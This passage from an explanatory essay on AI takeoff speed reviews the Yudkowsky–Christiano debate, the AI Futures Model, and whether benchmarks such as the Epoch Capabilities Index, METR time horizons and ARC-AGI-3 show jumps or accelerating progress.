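Yudkowsky's other main example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design, but they have less than 10 percent of humanity's impact on its environment. Christiano had answered that evolution was not trying to produce animals that could do science or build cities, while AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so they will probably find and sell weaker versions first. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's goal was irrelevant, because the example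 shows that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities. The example does seem to show this, unless most of humanity's advantage comes from language and shared knowledge, as AI Impacts suggested. But it doesn't show whether useful, weaker AI will come first.

Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in each field until its output matched that of humans. Overall progress would then speed up noticeably, because AI would be improving faster than the humans it was overtaking. He expected AI to pass humans at research when it was improving about as fast as they were, with its impact doubling in something like a year, not when it could already double its abilities in seconds. He also thought large leaps were more likely in neglected fields, but expected spending on AI research and hardware to reach trillions of dollars.

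Takeoff can be very fast even without a jump. Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after six months and again after three. If each doubling continued to take half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a single year, though real research would reach some limit first. Christiano also allowed for a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI for AI research and later changed their minds.

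Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mostly about whether AI just below the critical level would be useful enough to change the world. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would gradually improve and speed up programming considerably before any takeoff. By late 2025 many AI researchers said that AI was speeding up their work, which fits this prediction but doesn't rule out a threshold at a higher level of ability.

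### Recent takeoff models

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It assumes gradual acceleration and uses the same formulas throughout, with no built-in jump or sudden change in growth rate. In the model's first stage, AI gradually takes over coding until it can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. In the second, AI becomes as good as the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, an ability the group calls research taste. In the third, AI improves itself without human help.

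Whether takeoff is fast depends mostly on research taste. Better taste lets AI learn more from each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last. If not, progress slows until developers get more computing power. In some of the group's simulations, it takes only months to go from AI that matches the best human researchers to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In others, the acceleration dies out and the transition takes much longer.

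With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year after coding is fully automated, and a 43 percent chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

AI Impacts had written that quantitative models showing very fast growth would strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion. This model strengthens it only partly, because the group had data for some of the model's numbers and guessed the rest. The model also can't estimate how likely a jump is, because its formulas leave jumps out.

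The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate of acceleration. When AI Futures Project replaced its model from April 2025, its median date for automated coding moved three to five years later, mainly because the group now assumed less help from AI before coding was fully automated. New evidence about AI's progress had a smaller effect. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly more.

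## Jumps and rate changes in AI performance

### Image recognition and chess

AI Impacts' historical study included two cases from AI itself, and neither had a jump of ten years.

ImageNet was an annual contest, begun in 2010, in which programs labelled images. In its first two years, every team got at least 25 percent of the labels wrong. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet got only 16.4 percent wrong, while every other team stayed above 25. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. The researchers preferred the logarithm and the reciprocal because going from 50 to 49 percent is much easier than going from 2 to 1, so an error rate is unlikely to fall in a straight line. Two years of earlier contests were too few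 to show the shape of the trend, so even a much larger jump would have been hard to call robust.

Chess has a far longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and gives them Elo ratings, which predict the chance of winning from the gap in points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump was one of four years in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The association moved some programs to faster computers at the same time, and the average program gained 120 points. The jump was larger on the Swedish list than on two lists whose hardware had not changed, by roughly the same amount, so the new computers probably account for part of it.

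IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the ratings show no notable jump that year. They don't include Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware. The match was famous because a machine had passed the best human, which can happen during steady progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, whereas the best models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

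Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives the current record as 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set it in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169. Those five points equal about four months of progress at the recent rate, and AI Impacts would subtract the time since the previous record from that. A ten-year jump at that rate would take 140 points, which is more than the gap between the record and the weakest model in Epoch's data, a small one from 2023 that scores 54. Even at the old rate of 6 points a year, a ten-year jump would take 60 points, and AI has gained only 48 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

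The best candidate for a jump is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch fitted one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest, and in September 2024 the lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' formula gives a larger figure because it uses only the first and last records before the jump. The record rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024, or 3 points a year. Three months later, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6. That 6.6-point gain equals 2.2 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the three months it took leaves a jump of about two years.

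On a trend this fast, a new model will therefore hardly ever be enough years ahead to count as a jump, however capable it is. By contrast, the temperature record for superconductors rose so slowly before 1986 that beating it by only about 4 K put a material ten years ahead. AI has had no ten-year jumps mostly because it was already improving so quickly.

### Scatter and breaks in slope

One alternative is to compare a new record with the usual scatter around the trend. Epoch's trend line reaches about 168 in early November 2026, and Epoch expected the next record model to score between 164 and 174 with 90 percent probability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. This is a little surprising, but one record in twenty should land above the range by chance. Several records in a row above the range would be much better evidence that the rate had changed.

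A score inside the range doesn't prove that nothing has changed, either. In September 2024 the range for models without reasoning was about 127 to 138, and o1-mini's score fell inside it. o1 clearly exceeded the range only in December, when it scored 142.7 and the upper limit was 139. Epoch calculated these ranges afterwards, from data that run to February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have had less data.

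Another method is to test for a break in slope. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked at the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a single straight line, and then two lines that met at a corner, trying 5,000 possible dates for the corner. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra complexity. The evidence still favoured two lines, by 13.5 to 1 on one criterion and 5.7 to 1 on the other. When they repeatedly drew new samples from their data, two lines fit better on these criteria about 90 and 80 percent of the time, respectively. The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90 percent interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023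 to August 2024 for the date.

That interval ends just before the first reasoning models, although Epoch connects the speedup with them. The mismatch may arise because the two lines had to meet, which left no room for a jump. The separate lines for reasoning and other models, when extended, cross in about February 2024. A jump in September combined with a faster rate can therefore look like a change in slope several months earlier, with no jump.

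Epoch AI's next analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), did allow for a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve on four metrics: the index, METR's measure of task length, a set of mathematics tests, and a programming test called WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this as they added more data. On the first three metrics, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. These lines imply both a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast.

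So the reasoning models look like a small version of the historical pattern, in which a new method brings a jump and then a faster rate. But several smoothly accelerating curves, which have neither a jump nor a sudden change in growth rate, predicted nearly as well. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break.

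The speedup may also be limited to certain kinds of work. WeirdML V2 showed no speedup, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which makes it easy for developers to train models on such problems.

The index's scale may also be uneven. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. If the upper part of the scale were stretched, steady progress would look like gradual acceleration. Smooth stretching can't create a sudden jump or an abrupt change in growth rate, but 17 uncertain scores are too few to distinguish an abrupt change in growth rate from a gradual one. High scores also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2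 Astra at real work?*, found that six models, including the two at the top of the index, all fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a metric with more natural units. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The version of the data that Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analysed has 170 tasks. METR finds the horizon by fitting this curve to each model's results:

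chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

According to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure would be 26 minutes if METR required success 80 percent of the time, but horizons at that standard double about as quickly. Globaia puts the longest horizon at about 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable.

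Horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, but several estimates suggest that they now double faster. METR says the doubling time may be as short as three months for models released after 2024. Epoch AI found that progress became 40 percent faster after October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Its later analysis found a speedup of two to three times, which would shorten the seven months to between 2.3 and 3.5. Globaia estimates four months. All these estimates indicate that progress became faster, but the differences between them are large. A horizon that doubles every five months grows about fivefold in a year, and one that doubles every 2.5 months grows nearly thirtyfold.

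Individual measurements are too rough to narrow this down quickly. For example, the horizon of Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model from 2024, is about 5 minutes, with a range of 2.4 to 10.3 minutes. The range extends roughly one doubling in either direction, so a single model that seems seven months ahead of the old trend may not be ahead.

AI Impacts' threshold is no more useful for the horizon than for the index. At one doubling every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply the horizon by about 145,000. If one model could only do one-minute tasks, the next would have to do tasks that take more than a year of full-time work.

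### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 looks like a much better example of a jump. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a test of how efficiently AI agents learn to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a score of 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

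This is extremely fast progress, but it can't be classified as a jump or a change in growth rate because the test has no earlier trend to compare it with. The first scores were also so close to zero that years of earlier improvement might not have shown up in them, just as the record for crossing the Atlantic didn't reflect the early progress of aircraft that couldn't yet cross.

The ceiling of 100 percent also distorts the later scores. If the ability a test measures improves steadily, and the chance of success follows the same kind of curve as METR's, the score takes about as long to rise from 1 to 10 percent as from 10 to 50, from 50 to 90, or from 90 to 99. On a graph, progress seems to speed up and then slow down, even though the underlying ability improves steadily throughout.

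Scores also depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points more than with the standard one. If the organisers had changed setups partway through, the record would have jumped for the same reason that chess ratings did in 2008.

### The dispute over the shape of the curve

If the doubling time of horizons keeps shrinking, their growth is superexponential, or faster than exponential. A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts out almost exponential, grows fastest at an inflection point halfway up, and then levels off at a ceiling.

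Early on, a sigmoid and an exponential are nearly identical. At a tenth of its ceiling, a sigmoid is only 10 percent below the exponential it started out following. Even at the inflection point, it is only one doubling below the exponential, which is about the uncertainty in a single model's horizon.

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve the slowdown had already begun. The sigmoid fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. They also measured the error on the same 15 models used for the fit.

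The single sigmoid does not fit later data. Its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. That is far below the 17 hours that Globaia reports for the following April.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. Basic abilities pass their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. They proved that a product of several evenly spaced sigmoids can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, an apparently smooth trend depends on a new breakthrough arriving whenever an old one runs out. The two-sigmoid forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so earlier data can't distinguish between them, and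 by then horizons were in the range that METR measures least reliably. Ge and colleagues wrote that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. Their work shows that a plateau was compatible with 15 data points, but not that one was likely.

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposed a way to detect superexponential growth. The method smooths a series of scores, estimates its third derivative (how quickly the acceleration is changing), and looks for periods when this is positive. In simulations it detected 85 to 95 percent of the true cases and gave false alarms in 5 to 15 percent of the others. Orban did not have suitable real data, so the simulations don't show whether AI's growth is superexponential.

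A more basic problem with the criterion is that an ordinary exponential also has a positive third derivative. A more direct test is whether the doubling time is getting shorter, which Orban acknowledges a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee. Estimating third derivatives also requires much smoother data than a dozen or two records can provide, since each derivative magnifies the noise.

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in the essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Alexander accepts that all exponential trends eventually level off and gives the airspeed record as an example: several generations of engines each reached their limits, and then nobody paid to develop a faster one. But Alexander objects to assuming that a trend is about to level off. Forecasters have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates and the growth of solar power would do so. Alexander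 chose these examples because the predictions failed, so they don't show how often people predict plateaus too early.

Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend. For instance, an engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last generation of engines. For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, seven years before the essay, the law implies a 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent, chance that it ends within two years.

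This answer depends on when the current trend began. If reasoning models started a new trend in September 2024, it is a little over two years old, and the same rule gives nearly even odds that it will change within the next two years. The rule doesn't predict whether the change would be to faster growth or to a plateau.
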